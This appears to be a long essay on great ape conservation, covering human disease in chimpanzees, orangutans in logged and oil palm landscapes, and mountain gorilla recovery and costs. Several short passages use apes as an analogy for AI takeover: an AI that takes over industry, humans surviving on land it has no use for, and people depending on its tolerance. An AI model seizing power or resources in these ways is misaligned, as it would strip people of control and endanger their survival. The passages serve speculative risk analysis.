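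For years conservationists recommended such rules without good evidence that they worked. *Masking, distancing and quarantines keep chimps safe from human disease, study shows* (Mittan, 2025) describes the first systematic test known to Jacob Negrey, who led it. In 2017, after the outbreak at Ngogo, researchers there began wearing masks, keeping at least six metres away, cleaning their hands and changing clothes before entering the forest. The chimpanzees went from coughing 1.73% of the time to 0.356%, and then to 0.075% once researchers arriving from abroad had to quarantine for a week. Faecal samples also contained less human virus after the 2017 rules began. The fall of more than 95% in coughing is encouraging, but the study covered only one site and had no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be luck.

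Weary and colleagues saw no respiratory symptoms in the Kanyawara chimpanzees from April to December 2020, while the COVID-19 lockdown kept human infections low. The difference from the months before was not statistically significant. Jochum and colleagues knew of no COVID-19 outbreak in habituated wild apes by early 2026, even though staff and visitors at ape research sites had caught the disease.

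Vaccinating the apes themselves is another option. Mugisha and colleagues tested 42 chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary, nearly all of which had received the human oral polio vaccine up to nine years earlier. Between 65% and 86% had antibodies, depending on the type of poliovirus. Goldberg has argued for giving oral vaccines to wild apes, but getting enough doses into them is much harder. Vaccinating the people around them is simpler and also protects those people.

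Visitors and guides don't always follow the rules for visiting gorillas. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports on an assessment of gorilla tourism in Uganda and Rwanda, presented in October 2026, which covered 250 people, including tourists, tour operators, park managers and local residents. About 95% had pledged to follow the rules and 74% had attended training, but only 33% had told tourists about the pledge. The assessors found weak enforcement, unregulated tipping, attempts to herd gorillas towards places convenient for tourists, and advertising photographs that seemed to show people too close to the animals.

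These figures don't measure how often tourists come too close, and a pledge is weak evidence of good behaviour. Visitors and guides both have an incentive to break the rules, because the visitor gets a better view and the guide may get a bigger tip, while any illness usually appears after the visitor has left. In late September 2026, a Ugandan wildlife official told Xinhua that human disease was among the biggest threats to mountain gorillas.

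### Harm from people who mean well

The first researchers to habituate apes could not have known how many would die of human colds, so they had more excuse than a tourist who takes off a mask for a photograph today. But they did have reasons to worry. Proof that human colds were killing apes came in 2008, 26 years after habituation began at Taï, and Goldberg was surprised that anyone found the results surprising.

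Ending all contact would probably lead to more ape deaths than it prevented. Researchers at Taï kept poachers away, and chimpanzees were more common around the research and tourism sites than expected, given how easily poachers could reach those sites. According to the Max Planck Society, this benefit outweighed the deaths from disease. The society's scientists ran the research project, but their evidence on poaching came from repeated surveys, and they also published the evidence against themselves.

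Bostrom, Russell and Ngo base their versions of the gorilla problem on superior power and conflicting goals. Comparing these outbreaks to AI extends their argument, because an AI that wished people well could still harm them if it didn't know where they were vulnerable. For example, an assistant that always had a good answer might gradually leave people less able to make decisions for themselves. Such harm could spread further than a chimpanzee outbreak, which usually stays within one community, because a single AI system could affect a billion users at once.

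People harmed by a superhuman AI would have a large advantage over the chimpanzees because they could tell it what was wrong. The Taï chimpanzees couldn't say when they had started getting sick, so researchers needed fresh carcasses and laboratory tests to prove that people had infected them. Once they had proof, the researchers put on masks because they cared about the chimpanzees. A well-meaning AI would probably change its behaviour too, if it believed what people told it.

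## How apes survive in landscapes that people have changed

Many of the remaining great apes live outside intact forest. More than 80% of orangutans live in forests that people use or on land that people have transformed, and in West African countries roughly 45% to 81% of chimpanzees live outside protected areas. These figures come from *Apes in the Anthropocene*, a 2015 review by Hockings, McLennan and colleagues, which concludes that apes can be very flexible where nobody hunts them and some natural forest remains.

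### How apes adjust

Chimpanzees eat crops where farms have replaced forest. They usually start with fruit and add staple foods later. At Bossou, a village in Guinea where a small group lives among the fields, they dig up cassava when they lack better food. They stay closer together when feeding on crops than when feeding in the wild. They don't do this in abandoned orchards, so the reason is probably fear of people.

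At Kibale in Uganda, chimpanzees that enter cropland travel with more males and call less than those deep in the forest. Some feed on unguarded maize at night, a habit that *Wild Chimpanzees on the Edge* links to habitat loss around the park. Many chimpanzees in that community were born with deformities, and the study suggests that farm chemicals on the crops may be a cause.

Orangutans in plantations often walk on the ground, which is quieter than climbing through palm fronds and may help them avoid people. It also makes them easier to hunt and exposes them to new diseases.

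Some Bossou chimpanzees can disable wire snares without getting hurt. But elsewhere, snares have injured the limbs of 21% of the chimpanzees at Budongo in Uganda and 16% of the mountain gorillas at Karisoke in Rwanda. Gorillas normally eat nettles using a six-step process that takes both hands, but those with a damaged hand can still do it by using a foot, the mouth or a stump.

At Bulindi, also in Uganda, chimpanzees have to cross a busy main road to reach food. *Running the Risk* (Tellier, Druelle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 129 filmed crossings and found that the animals took some precautions but were less watchful than expected. The chimpanzees had probably grown used to the road before contractors widened and paved it in 2018. A taxi had already killed one adult female there, and the road authorities have since built speed humps near the spot.

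### Orangutans in logged forest and oil palm

*Densities of Bornean orang‐utans (Pongo pygmaeus morio) in heavily degraded forest* (Seaman, Bernard and colleagues, 2019) uses nest counts to estimate orangutan densities in three kinds of forest in Sabah. The estimates are 2.32 orangutans per square kilometre in forest recovering from logging, 2.35 where companies had recently taken all the remaining valuable trees, and 0.82 in patches of forest left inside oil palm estates. They rely on values from other sites to convert nests to animals, so the differences between habitats are more reliable than the densities themselves.

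Orangutans can evidently live in logged forest. The nearby Ulu Segama reserve, much of it logged more than once, has about 2,300 of them. Their number seems to have stayed fairly level since 2002, so this population is probably sustaining itself. The survey can't establish whether the same is true in the forest stripped of its last valuable trees, because logging there had ended only two to five years earlier, too recently for a change in births to show.

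The orangutan density for oil palm estates can also mislead, because it applies only to the leftover forest, and most of an estate is palms. *Understanding the Impacts of Land-Use Policies on a Threatened Species* estimates that turning a forest into a plantation kills or displaces more than 95% of its orangutans.

Some apes stay in landscapes that people have changed. *Of Pongo, palms and perceptions* (Ancrenaz, Oram and colleagues, 2014) describes orangutans in the lower Kinabatangan, a floodplain in Sabah where oil palm has replaced most of the forest. The orangutans sometimes slept in the palms and ate the fruit, but about 90% of their traces were within 50 metres of natural forest. A helicopter survey in 2008 found nests in 32 small, isolated patches of forest. By 2012, landowners had cleared 14 of them and were clearing three more.

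Marc Ancrenaz, who has worked there since 1998, also kept seeing females with babies in the plantations. "Year after year, they were still there," he says in Mongabay's *Forest patches amid agriculture are key to orangutan survival* (2021).

### Extinction debt

Animals that have survived in a changed landscape for many years may still be dying out. Ecologists use the term "extinction debt" for future losses that past habitat damage has made inevitable. The term usually refers to whole species, but the same thing can happen to a single population.

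If a forest held 100 female orangutans, all aged 15, but no longer had enough food for any infant to survive, about 78 of the females would still be alive 25 years later. This assumes the 99% annual survival rate that *Orangutan movement and population dynamics across human-modified landscapes* (Seaman, Voigt and colleagues, 2021) uses for adults that nobody hunts. Surveyors would still find plenty of fresh nests, but all the females would be dead within roughly another 15 years.

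Apes fleeing a cleared area can also crowd into the remaining forest, which makes it look healthier than it is. The lower Kinabatangan may be an example. In the early 1960s it had about 8,000 square kilometres of forest and, at a cautious estimate, 4,000 orangutans, or 0.5 per square kilometre. When Ancrenaz and colleagues published their study, about 750 square kilometres of forest and 800 orangutans remained, or about 1.1 per square kilometre. Either the early estimate was too low or the remaining forest holds more orangutans than it can support for long.

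Births are better evidence of survival than nests. A second study, *Importance of Small Forest Fragments in Agricultural Landscapes for Maintaining Orangutan Metapopulations* (Ancrenaz, Oram and colleagues, 2021), reports that at least eight female orangutans had lived for over ten years in Kinabatangan fragments smaller than half a square kilometre and had raised young there. It also reports females with young in 21 of 70 fragments elsewhere on Borneo. But a daughter normally settles near her mother, and a fragment smaller than half a square kilometre has little room for a second female. Nobody yet knows whether enough daughters find somewhere to breed.

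Seaman and colleagues tried to answer this with a simulation of about 2,080 square kilometres of Sabah, much of it oil palm. They modelled only females, over 100 years, under four policies.

| Forest that landowners keep | Females after 100 years, whole area | Females on farmland only |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly protected forest | 445 | Under 1 |
| Also steep slopes and 20-metre strips along rivers | 450 | 20 |
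| Also the patches required for sustainable palm oil certification | 612 | 181 |
| Wider river strips and larger patches | 645 | 214 |

Keeping patches clearly helps in the model, partly because orangutans can use them as stepping stones between larger forests. It is less certain that the farmland populations would last. The model assumes that oil palm fragments can support as many orangutans as now live in them. This estimate is too high if some of today's animals are survivors of an earlier, larger population. The model also assumes that people kill few orangutans and that females with enough space give birth every six years, more often than they do in the wild.

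Conservationists generally doubt that an isolated population of fewer than 50 orangutans can last. Orangutans in small forest fragments may survive as part of a larger population if males can reach them and young females can leave. Without this movement, they are probably dying out slowly.

### Chimpanzees among farms

Bulindi had about 30 chimpanzees in 2006–2008. Between 2006 and 2014, people cleared about 80% of the forest for farming, and the main fragments the chimpanzees used shrank from 122 hectares to 26. *Gastrointestinal parasite infections and self-medication in wild chimpanzees* reports that the group was down to 19 in 2012–2013. The group had 22 members at the end of 2021.

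A gain of three animals in about nine years could easily be luck. Some of the chimpanzees lost earlier may have left rather than died, because females often move between groups. Born Free's *What happened to Jemima and Jackie, the chimpanzees?* describes a mother and daughter from Bulindi who disappeared for four years before people found them again.

The group is too small to last by itself, but it has neighbours on the farmland between the Budongo and Bugoma forests, where at least ten chimpanzee communities live. An early estimate put their total at about 70, but a genetic census found 256 to 319, as *Molecular identification of Oesophagostomum spp. from ‘village’ chimpanzees in Uganda* reports. The higher figure reflects better counting, so it doesn't show that the population has grown.

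Chimpanzees that are cut off from others have worse prospects. In July 2026, a tour company whose charitable trust monitors the chimpanzees of Uganda's Kyambura Gorge said that the project had identified 25 of them and described their gene pool as tiny (Volcanoes Safaris, 2026). The isolated chimpanzees at Bossou are dying out despite their skill with snares and cassava. Their group had about 20 members for decades but fewer than ten by the late 2010s, and hardly any newcomers had replaced those that died or left.

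### The animals stay and some of their traditions go

Chimpanzees learn many skills from one another, so communities differ in what they do. Only some crack nuts, fish for algae with sticks or cool off in caves. In *Human impact erodes chimpanzee behavioral diversity*, Kühl and colleagues (2019) tested whether communities near people have fewer of these behaviours. They recorded which of 31 behaviours researchers had found in each of 144 communities, combining existing records with nine years of fieldwork at 46 locations in 15 countries. They measured human impact from factors such as roads and the number of people nearby, according to Inside Science.

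On average, a behaviour was 88% less likely to occur where human impact was high than where it was low. For example, a behaviour with a 50% chance of occurring in a remote community would have a 6% chance in a heavily disturbed one. The pattern held no matter how the researchers grouped the behaviours.

Kühl and colleagues suggest that people use up the resources that some chimpanzee behaviours depend on and disrupt the learning that passes these behaviours on. A young chimpanzee can't learn to crack nuts if the skilled adults have died or the nut trees are gone. Chimpanzees may also avoid noisy activities to stay unnoticed.

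The study compared different communities rather than following the same ones over time, so it can't prove that the disturbed communities once had the missing behaviours. Researchers may also have overlooked some behaviours, since shy animals are harder to watch, and a fixed list of behaviours leaves out new ones. *Inter-community behavioural variation confirmed through indirect methods in four neighbouring chimpanzee communities* reports behaviours in Guinea-Bissau that nobody had recorded before, and also reports that old ones can reappear after years of absence. The 88% difference is very large, though, and missed observations probably explain only part of it.

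It is unclear whether losing a tradition threatens chimpanzees' survival. Cracking nuts gives them substantial extra energy, but according to *Environmental variability supports chimpanzee behavioural diversity*, no evidence yet links any of the 31 behaviours to how many young they raise. A community could therefore lose much of what its ancestors knew how to do without shrinking, and a census would not detect the loss.

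### Local tolerance

Even a flexible ape can't survive for long near people who try to kill it. In the Borneo-wide simulation by Seaman and colleagues, removing 2% of the orangutans a year caused a steep decline, whereas clearing every forest fragment of up to 50 square kilometres made the final population only about 4% smaller.

People tolerate apes more readily when the apes do them little harm. In the Kinabatangan, 69% of the plantation workers who had reliably reported seeing orangutans said that the animals did no harm to mature palms beyond breaking leaves, and a small test found no significant loss of fruit. However, orangutans can badly damage young palms. At Bossou, many villagers traditionally regard the chimpanzees as sacred. They also cut back plants along paths so that people and chimpanzees don't surprise each other.

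Chimpanzees occasionally attack people, and most of the victims are children, so people have some reason not to tolerate them nearby. In Uganda's Kagadi district, people and chimpanzees lived alongside each other for generations while the forest gave both enough space and food. *As forests vanish, chimpanzees are turning into human threat in Kagadi* (Serugo, 2026) reports that this coexistence is breaking down as hungry chimpanzees come into gardens and trading centres.

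Farmers can protect their crops without killing apes. At Budongo, a man with a stick kept chimpanzees out of a field by patrolling its edge, though patrolling took a lot of time. In Sumatra, researchers gave randomly chosen farms noise cannons and nets that blocked orangutans' routes through the trees. Orangutans then fed on crops less at those farms and more at the others.

Even people who tolerate apes sometimes move them. From 2007 to 2017, rescuers moved between 621 and 1,845 wild orangutans out of forest fragments in Indonesian Borneo, often because they assumed the animals would not survive there. At least 90% of those caught were healthy, and the few tracked afterwards struggled to survive. Ancrenaz and colleagues argue that such rescues should be a last resort, because removing orangutans can break the links between populations.

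Apes can also lose access to land through decisions that aren't about them. In July 2012, one Kinabatangan landowner dug a trench to keep elephants out of a plantation, and researchers found no signs of orangutans there for the rest of the study.

### Could people live in the margins of an AI economy?

The Kinabatangan forest fragments survived mostly on limestone, steep slopes and swamps, where oil palm grows badly. People might similarly live on land that an AI-run economy had no use for, and they could do much more with it than an orangutan can. They would need breathable air, clean water, temperatures they and their crops could tolerate, and enough soil and sunlight to grow food.

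That might be enough for some people, but not for eight billion. About a billion people were alive in 1800, before synthetic fertiliser and electric power. Much of today's population depends on both, so an AI that took over industry would have to keep supplying fertiliser and power or leave people the means to produce their own. It also couldn't set aside part of the atmosphere for people, the way a plantation owner can leave a patch of forest standing.

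People would also depend on the AI's tolerance, which might not survive an attempt to take back land or power stations.

If many people were still alive decades after such a change, that would be weak evidence that they were safe, because human adults live at least as long as orangutans. It would be more reassuring if people born after the change were raising children of their own.

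## How protection works where it works

The mountain gorilla is the only kind of great ape whose numbers are clearly rising, and it gets more human care than any other wild ape. It lives in two separate forests surrounded by farmland. One covers the Virunga volcanoes, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. The other covers Bwindi, in Uganda, and a small reserve just across the Congolese border.

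### From 254 gorillas to 1,063

The Virunga population fell from 275 in 1971 to 254 in 1981, according to Robbins, Gray and colleagues (2011), in *Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas*. People there did not traditionally hunt gorillas for meat, but snares and the trade in infants killed some. The gorillas also lost land as Rwanda repeatedly turned forest over to farming, and its Volcanoes National Park is now about a third of its original size.

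The later Virunga counts come from *Virunga 2015-2016 Surveys* (Hickey, Granjon and colleagues, 2019), and the Bwindi counts come from *Bwindi-Sarambwe 2018 Surveys* (Hickey, Uzabaho and colleagues, 2019).

| Census | Virunga gorillas | Bwindi gorillas |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 275 | |
| 1981 | 254 | |
| 1989 | 320 | |
| 2003 | 380 | |
| 2010–2011 | 480 | 400 |
| 2015–2016 | 604 | |
| 2018 | | 459 |

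The Virunga figures imply growth of about 2.5% a year between 1981 and 2016. The early counts are rough; Mongabay's *East Africa's mountain gorilla population now numbers more than 1,000* (2018), for example, puts the 1981 low at 242. Less is known about Bwindi's history, but *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* reports little or no growth there before 2009.

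In recent censuses, teams walked the whole forest along compass lines, followed fresh gorilla trails to nests and collected dung. Laboratories then used DNA from the dung to tell individuals apart. Adding these animals to the known members of habituated groups gives a minimum count, because teams always miss some gorillas.

The 2018 survey of Bwindi gives an idea of how many gorilla groups a count can miss. Teams swept the forest twice and found 33 unmonitored groups, but only 14 of them turned up in both sweeps. If each sweep found about the same number of groups, it found roughly 60% of those present, and the two sweeps together would miss about 16%. There would then be around 39 unmonitored groups. For the Virungas, *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif mountain gorilla population* cites an estimate of 639 to 669 gorillas, compared with the minimum count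 of 604.

Searching harder also makes a population seem to grow faster. Teams put nearly twice as much effort into the 2015–2016 Virunga census as into the previous one. At Bwindi, one of the two sweeps in 2011 was so disjointed that gorillas could slip past the teams, as The Conversation's *We don't know how many mountain gorillas live in the wild* explains. Better counting therefore probably accounts for some of the recent increase. The monitored groups did grow, though. People see them every day and record each birth and death.

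The usual total of 1,063 mountain gorillas combines 604 in the Virungas with 459 at Bwindi. The veterinary charity Gorilla Doctors published it in December 2019, in *New Mountain Gorilla Numbers Announced!* (2019), but allAfrica's *Mountain Gorilla Population Rises to 1,063 Amid Calls to End Illegal Tracking* (2026) presents it as newly announced, up from about 300 in 1990. The 1990 figure is too low, since the Virungas alone had 320 gorillas in 1989. Early results from the latest census show growth, but there was no total yet at the end of September 2026, when a Ugandan official told Xinhua that researchers were still analysing the samples.

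### Patrols, vets and tourists

Protection became much more intensive in the 1980s. Rangers patrol the whole Virunga forest and remove more than 1,500 snares a year. When Robbins and colleagues wrote, the parks and charities had over 50 field staff for every 100 square kilometres, more than 20 times the world average for protected areas. That comes to at least 225 people for about 400 gorillas.

As well as patrols, habituated gorillas have a team that stays with each group throughout the day, keeps poachers away and notices when an animal is hurt or ill. Vets go into the forest to remove snares and treat pneumonia, usually only when an animal's life is in danger. Robbins and colleagues call this "extreme" conservation because people try to help the animals as well as prevent harm.

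Tourism pays for much of the work. Nearly 20,000 people visited habituated gorillas in Rwanda in 2008, bringing the park service about $8 million. That is roughly $20,000 for each gorilla in the Virungas, including those outside Rwanda. Villages near the parks receive a share of the tourism revenue, which they can spend on projects that earn income. The Ugandan official who spoke to Xinhua said this had made people less likely to see gorillas as a threat.

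### Gorillas with and without daily care

About 70% of the Virunga gorillas were habituated to people by 2003, and the rest received only the ordinary patrols. Robbins and colleagues found that from 1967 to 2008, the number of habituated gorillas grew by 4.1% a year, while the number of unhabituated ones fell by 0.7% a year. At those rates, 100 habituated gorillas would become about 500 in 40 years, and 100 unhabituated ones would become about 75.

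The number of habituated gorillas had actually risen by 6.6% a year, from 30 to 339, but part of that increase came from people habituating more groups. Gorillas also moved between groups. The researchers therefore looked for the monthly growth rate that fitted the records once they had accounted for these changes:

gorillas this month = gorillas last month × (1 + monthly growth rate) + arrivals − departures

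They next estimated how much of the difference was due to vets, who had treated habituated gorillas 112 times: 42 times for snare wounds, 42 for respiratory disease and 28 for other problems. If every treated animal had died instead, the habituated groups would have grown by 2.2% a year. Veterinary care therefore accounts for at most 1.9 of the 4.8 percentage points between the two growth rates, or about 40%. Some of the animals would presumably have recovered without treatment, so the true share is probably smaller.

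Robbins and colleagues attribute most of the remaining 60% to better protection from poachers, after ruling out other explanations. Females bred about equally well in large and small groups, and in areas where food was scarce and where it was plentiful. In a computer simulation, chance alone changed the growth rate by only about 0.4 percentage points.

People chose which gorilla groups to habituate and give daily care, rather than assigning them at random. They probably preferred groups in places that researchers and tourists could reach safely, and those places may have been better for gorillas anyway. The correction for animals changing groups ignored age and sex, so it counted a young female with decades of breeding ahead of her the same as an old male. Guards beside the habituated groups may have pushed some poachers towards the other gorillas, which would exaggerate the measured benefit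 of daily care.

Even so, habituated gorillas did better in all five periods between censuses, and the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. The later Virunga census showed a similar pattern. Monitored gorillas increased by 4.4% a year between 2010 and 2016, after allowing for animals that moved. For unmonitored gorillas, Hickey and colleagues could only place the annual change between a 2.0% fall and a 5.1% rise.

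The unmonitored gorilla population seems to have grown little, if at all, on its own. Teams found 106 unmonitored gorillas in the single sweep of 2010, then 130 and 134 in two comparable sweeps in 2015 and 2016. But in the meantime 39 gorillas had moved from monitored to unmonitored groups, and only two had moved the other way. Those transfers alone would have raised the count from 106 to 143. The unmonitored groups may therefore have depended on a steady flow of gorillas from the groups with guards and vets.

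None of this measures what would happen without any protection, because the unhabituated gorillas also lived in one of the most heavily patrolled forests in Africa. Robbins and colleagues think the patrols prevented a severe decline. That is plausible given the decline of Grauer's gorillas nearby, but the Virungas had no unpatrolled gorillas for comparison.

### Estimating what would have happened otherwise

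The IUCN's Green Status deals with this problem by asking experts to estimate what would have happened. Assessors first divide a species' historical range into parts. Each part gets a weight, which is zero if the species has disappeared from it and highest if the population there has fully recovered. The recovery score is then:

score = 100 × sum of the weights ÷ (highest possible weight × number of parts)

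The assessment of eastern gorillas published in August 2026 counts the whole Bwindi–Virunga landscape as one part of their range. The mountain gorilla's score of 25% therefore means that this landscape received a quarter of the highest weight, not that a quarter of the original gorillas or forest remains. The assessment classes mountain gorillas as Largely Depleted and Grauer's gorillas, whose range has four parts, as Critically Depleted.

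Conservation legacy is the difference between a species' score today and the score it would have had without past conservation. If mountain gorillas would have died out without conservation, for instance, their legacy would be the full 25 points. Conservation dependence is the loss assessors expect within ten years if all the work stops, and conservation gain is the improvement they expect over the same period if it continues. A fourth measure, recovery potential, covers the next century.

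Senckenberg reports that past conservation has significantly improved the position of Grauer's gorillas, and that they would probably decline rapidly if conservation ended. Despite the fighting in eastern Congo, their numbers have stayed fairly stable for two decades in a few places, including two forests managed by local people, the Oku Community Reserve and the Nkuba Conservation Area. An ape specialist on the assessment recommends expanding such community forests (Solarz 2026, *A New IUCN Green Status Assessment on the Eastern Gorilla*).

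More than 60 experts contributed to or reviewed the assessment, most of them from the three countries where eastern gorillas live. Their estimates are still judgements about a past nobody can observe, and people who have spent their careers protecting gorillas may overestimate their achievements. The stable populations at Oku and Nkuba are better evidence, though gorillas may also have been safer there for other reasons.

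### Guards in other forests

Evidence from elsewhere in Africa suggests that apes can benefit from much less elaborate protection than they get in the Virungas. Tranquilli, Abedi-Lartey and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of conservation effort rapidly increases African great ape extinction risk*, looked at 109 parks, reserves and other managed areas in 16 countries where apes had lived. By the latest surveys, between 1990 and 2009, apes had disappeared or nearly disappeared from 14 of these areas.

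Apes were more likely to survive where guards, tourism, research or support from a conservation charity had been present for a larger share of the years studied. Guards and charity support predicted survival better than tourism and research did. Apes did worse where more people lived nearby, but conservation effort was a stronger predictor of survival than the number of people.

These results can't establish how much each activity contributes, because the activities tend to occur together. A charity may pay the guards, for example, and guards make it safer to run a research station. Charities may also prefer places where the apes already have good prospects. All 14 losses were in Ghana, Nigeria and Ivory Coast, so the study is weaker evidence about the large forests of central Africa.

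In *Guns, germs, and trees determine density and distribution of gorillas and chimpanzees*, Strindberg, Maisels and colleagues (2018) combined nest counts from 59 sites in five countries with data on roads, people, forest and Ebola. Among the factors that park managers can influence, the presence of guards best predicted how many western lowland gorillas lived in a place.

Guards even reversed the apparent effect of roads. Gorillas were scarcer near roads, which hunters use to reach them, in forests without guards, but more common near roads in forests with guards, probably because the leafy plants they eat grow well in the light that roads let in. The statistical model predicted 52% fewer gorillas in an unguarded forest 25 kilometres from a road than in a guarded forest half a kilometre from one.

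The comparison may overstate what guards achieve, because governments and charities often send them to forests that still have many gorillas. But that choice of forests can't easily explain why gorillas are common near roads only where there are guards. According to the same study, an estimated 59% of western lowland gorillas, or more than 210,000 animals, live in areas without guards.

Some of the guards work for logging companies. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international body that certifies responsibly managed forests, requires companies to limit hunting in their concessions. Certified companies close old logging roads, ban the transport of wild meat, give workers access to other meat and employ rangers. To test whether this helps, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues placed 474 automatic cameras in 14 concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo (*FSC-certified forest management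 benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, 2024). They paired each certified concession with a nearby uncertified one that had similar terrain and forest.

The cameras recorded mammals heavier than 100 kilograms, a class that includes gorillas and elephants, 2.7 times as often in certified concessions as in uncertified ones. Mammals under ten kilograms were about equally common in both. Hunters prefer large animals, so one would expect this pattern if certification reduced hunting. The teams also found fewer cartridges, snares and hunting camps in certified forest.

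Seven pairs is a small sample, and companies volunteer for certification, so the certified ones may already have been more careful. Animals that move around more also pass more cameras. The study also can't show which rule made the difference. But it is encouraging that a company can apparently cut timber for profit and keep far more large mammals than its neighbours do.

### What protection costs

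Staffing alone makes the Virunga model hard to copy. Protecting all western lowland gorillas with the same ratio of field staff to gorillas as the Virungas had would take about 200,000 people. Tourists could pay for only a small part of that, since most of these gorillas live far from hotels and good roads. Wages and veterinary care are also only part of the cost of protecting the mountain gorillas.

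The Batwa, who had lived in these forests by hunting and gathering, lost their homes. Rwanda removed them from the Virunga forest in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1991 Uganda turned Bwindi and its part of the Virungas into national parks and evicted the Batwa from both. Few had legal title to the land, so most received little or no compensation, and many became squatters or poorly paid labourers on other people's farms. Farther south, the creation of Kahuzi-Biega National Park, which protects Grauer's gorillas, displaced thousands more in the 1970s.

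In 2021 Uganda's Constitutional Court ruled that the Batwa had not received adequate compensation for their evictions and were entitled to redress. Removing them was probably unnecessary. They had lived beside gorillas since long before the parks existed, although they hunted antelope and their snares could have injured gorillas. Stable numbers of Grauer's gorillas in community-run forests also suggest that people can sometimes stay.

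More than 200 rangers have also been killed in Virunga National Park, on the Congolese side, since the park was founded in 1925. In April 2020 gunmen killed 12 rangers, a driver and four local people near its headquarters. Not all of these deaths resulted from protecting gorillas, because the park is many times larger than the gorillas' forest and armed groups also fight over its charcoal, fish and land.

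Despite this work, Hickey and colleagues found no decline in illegal activity in the Virungas between 2010 and 2016. Survey teams destroyed 384 snares and found a dead gorilla in one of them. In Bwindi, survey teams also found snares about as often in 2018 as in 2011. Protection there seems to work mostly by finding snares and treating injured gorillas, while people keep setting new snares.

The forests can't grow with the gorilla population. *Social and ecological factors alter stress physiology of Virunga mountain gorillas* gives their areas as 455 and 329 square kilometres. The human population density around Volcanoes National Park averages about 590 people per square kilometre and reaches almost 1,000 in one district. Rwanda has planned to enlarge the park by nearly a quarter, but this would mean moving thousands of farming families.

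At 2.5% growth a year, the Virunga gorilla population would double in about 28 years. Robbins and colleagues saw no sign that food was limiting births by 2008, but crowding can do harm in other ways. *Validating faecal glucocorticoid metabolite analysis in the Virunga mountain gorilla using a natural biological stressor* reports that encounters between groups had become up to six times as frequent in some areas. Fights during these encounters can kill adult males and infants.

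The gorillas also depend on people more than they used to. A habituated group has lost its fear of humans, so without guards it would be easier to shoot than an unhabituated one. It would also have no vet to treat any diseases it had caught from people. Senckenberg warns that the gains could quickly be reversed if the work stopped.

### Why people kept protecting them

Scientific curiosity about the gorillas and affection for them came before the money from tourism. The American zoologist Dian Fossey began habituating Virunga gorillas for research in 1967, more than a decade before tourism became important. At the end of 1977, poachers killed Digit, a young male she had known for years. She set up a fund in his name, and the publicity brought donations from people who would never see a gorilla. Robbins and colleagues date the growth of international concern to the late 1970s and 1980s, when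 researchers' findings and the threats to the gorillas became widely known.

Tourism income then gave governments a reason to keep land that farmers badly wanted. Ugandan officials still talk about gorillas largely as a source of income. At the celebrations that allAfrica reported in October 2026, the tourism minister's representative called them "a key tourism asset", and a local mayor said that people living near the park should benefit more. During the wars of the 1990s, when tourists stayed away, money from charities became especially important. Robbins and colleagues also think that the gorillas escaped much greater losses because all sides in the conflict recognised the value of tourism.

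National pride is harder to separate from income. Since 2005 Rwanda has held an annual public ceremony to name baby gorillas, which honours the animals and advertises the country to tourists. Elsewhere, custom has protected apes without payment. The model by Strindberg and colleagues predicted 61% to 88% more chimpanzees on the coast of Gabon, where people do not eat them, than in a part of the Republic of Congo where people do.

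No single motive seems to have been enough. Affection and scientific interest started the effort and helped it through the wars, and tourism paid for its growth to hundreds of staff. Tourists and researchers need habituated gorillas, so habituated groups benefited most, receiving the vets and the daily guards.

An AI might similarly protect people for a reason that applied to only some of them. If it kept humans to study them, it could learn a great deal from a few thousand and have little reason to look after the rest. Concern for people's own welfare would give it a reason to look after everyone.

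## Why protection fails although it costs humanity little

Most people would say they want great apes to survive. Every country with wild great apes bans killing them, and guards and vets have helped the mountain gorilla population grow. Their work costs very little compared with what humanity earns. Yet nearly every other kind of great ape is still declining.

Protection fails partly because people care less about apes than they say, since they can say they care without giving anything up. It also fails because the people who do care are mostly not the ones who decide what happens to the forest.

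### A billion dollars for orangutans

In *Effectiveness of 20 years of conservation investments in protecting orangutans* (2022), Santika, Sherman and colleagues added up what governments, charities, companies and communities spent on orangutans in Kalimantan, Sabah and Sumatra between 2000 and 2019. The total was $870 million, or $1.16 billion adjusted for inflation. Over those years, the average probability of finding orangutans in a given part of their range fell by about 20%.

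To estimate what the money achieved, Santika and colleagues built a statistical model of where orangutans live. It used survey data and, among other factors, the distance to each kind of conservation project. They predicted where orangutans would live if one kind of project had never existed. Habitat protection gave the best return overall. Spending $10,000 a year on it in a block of 25 square kilometres raised the probability of finding orangutans there by an average of 12%, compared with 9.2% for patrols. Rescuing orangutans, moving them elsewhere and restoring damaged forest did much less for the money.

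| Region | Yearly spending per km² of habitat | Orangutans per 25 km², 2000–2004 and 2015–2019 | Activity with the best return | Extra orangutans per 25 km² for $10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimantan | $85 | 17.4, then 13.8 | Habitat protection | 7.4 |
| Sabah | $676 | 13.9, then 11.4 | Public outreach | 2.2 |
| Sumatra | $272 | 10.3, then 8.7 | Patrols | 2.3 |

Sabah spent eight times as much per square kilometre as Kalimantan, but its orangutan density fell almost as fast, by 18% compared with 21%. The money may still have helped. Malaysian wages are higher, so each dollar bought less, and the margins of error are wide enough that the true declines may have differed a good deal.

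The estimated returns are also uncertain. Where organisations did not publish their costs, Santika and colleagues estimated them from those of similar organisations. Their model used distance from a project as a stand-in for its effect, so it treated a busy patrol and a token one alike. Hemanath Swarna, an economist who did not work on the study, points out in Mongabay's *How many orangutans does $1 billion save* (2022) that strong local institutions could both attract money and protect orangutans.

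In the same article Erik Meijaard, who co-wrote the study, says that 100,000 orangutans disappeared despite the spending and that perhaps 135,000 would have disappeared without it. If so, conservation prevented about a quarter of the losses, at roughly $33,000 for each orangutan saved. But the 100,000 figure doesn't match the 20% decline, which would require a starting population of half a million, more than anyone thinks there were. It presumably comes from the separate study of Borneo by Voigt and colleagues. Meijaard's comparison is best read as an expert's guess that the money helped but fell well short of stopping the decline.

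### Money spent, money needed and income given up

Spending on orangutans averaged $26 million a year in 2000–2005, or 0.7 millionths of world output, which averaged about $39 trillion. In 2015–2019 it averaged $67 million a year, or 0.8 millionths of an average world output of about $81 trillion. At the later rate, someone earning $50,000 a year would contribute about four cents a year.

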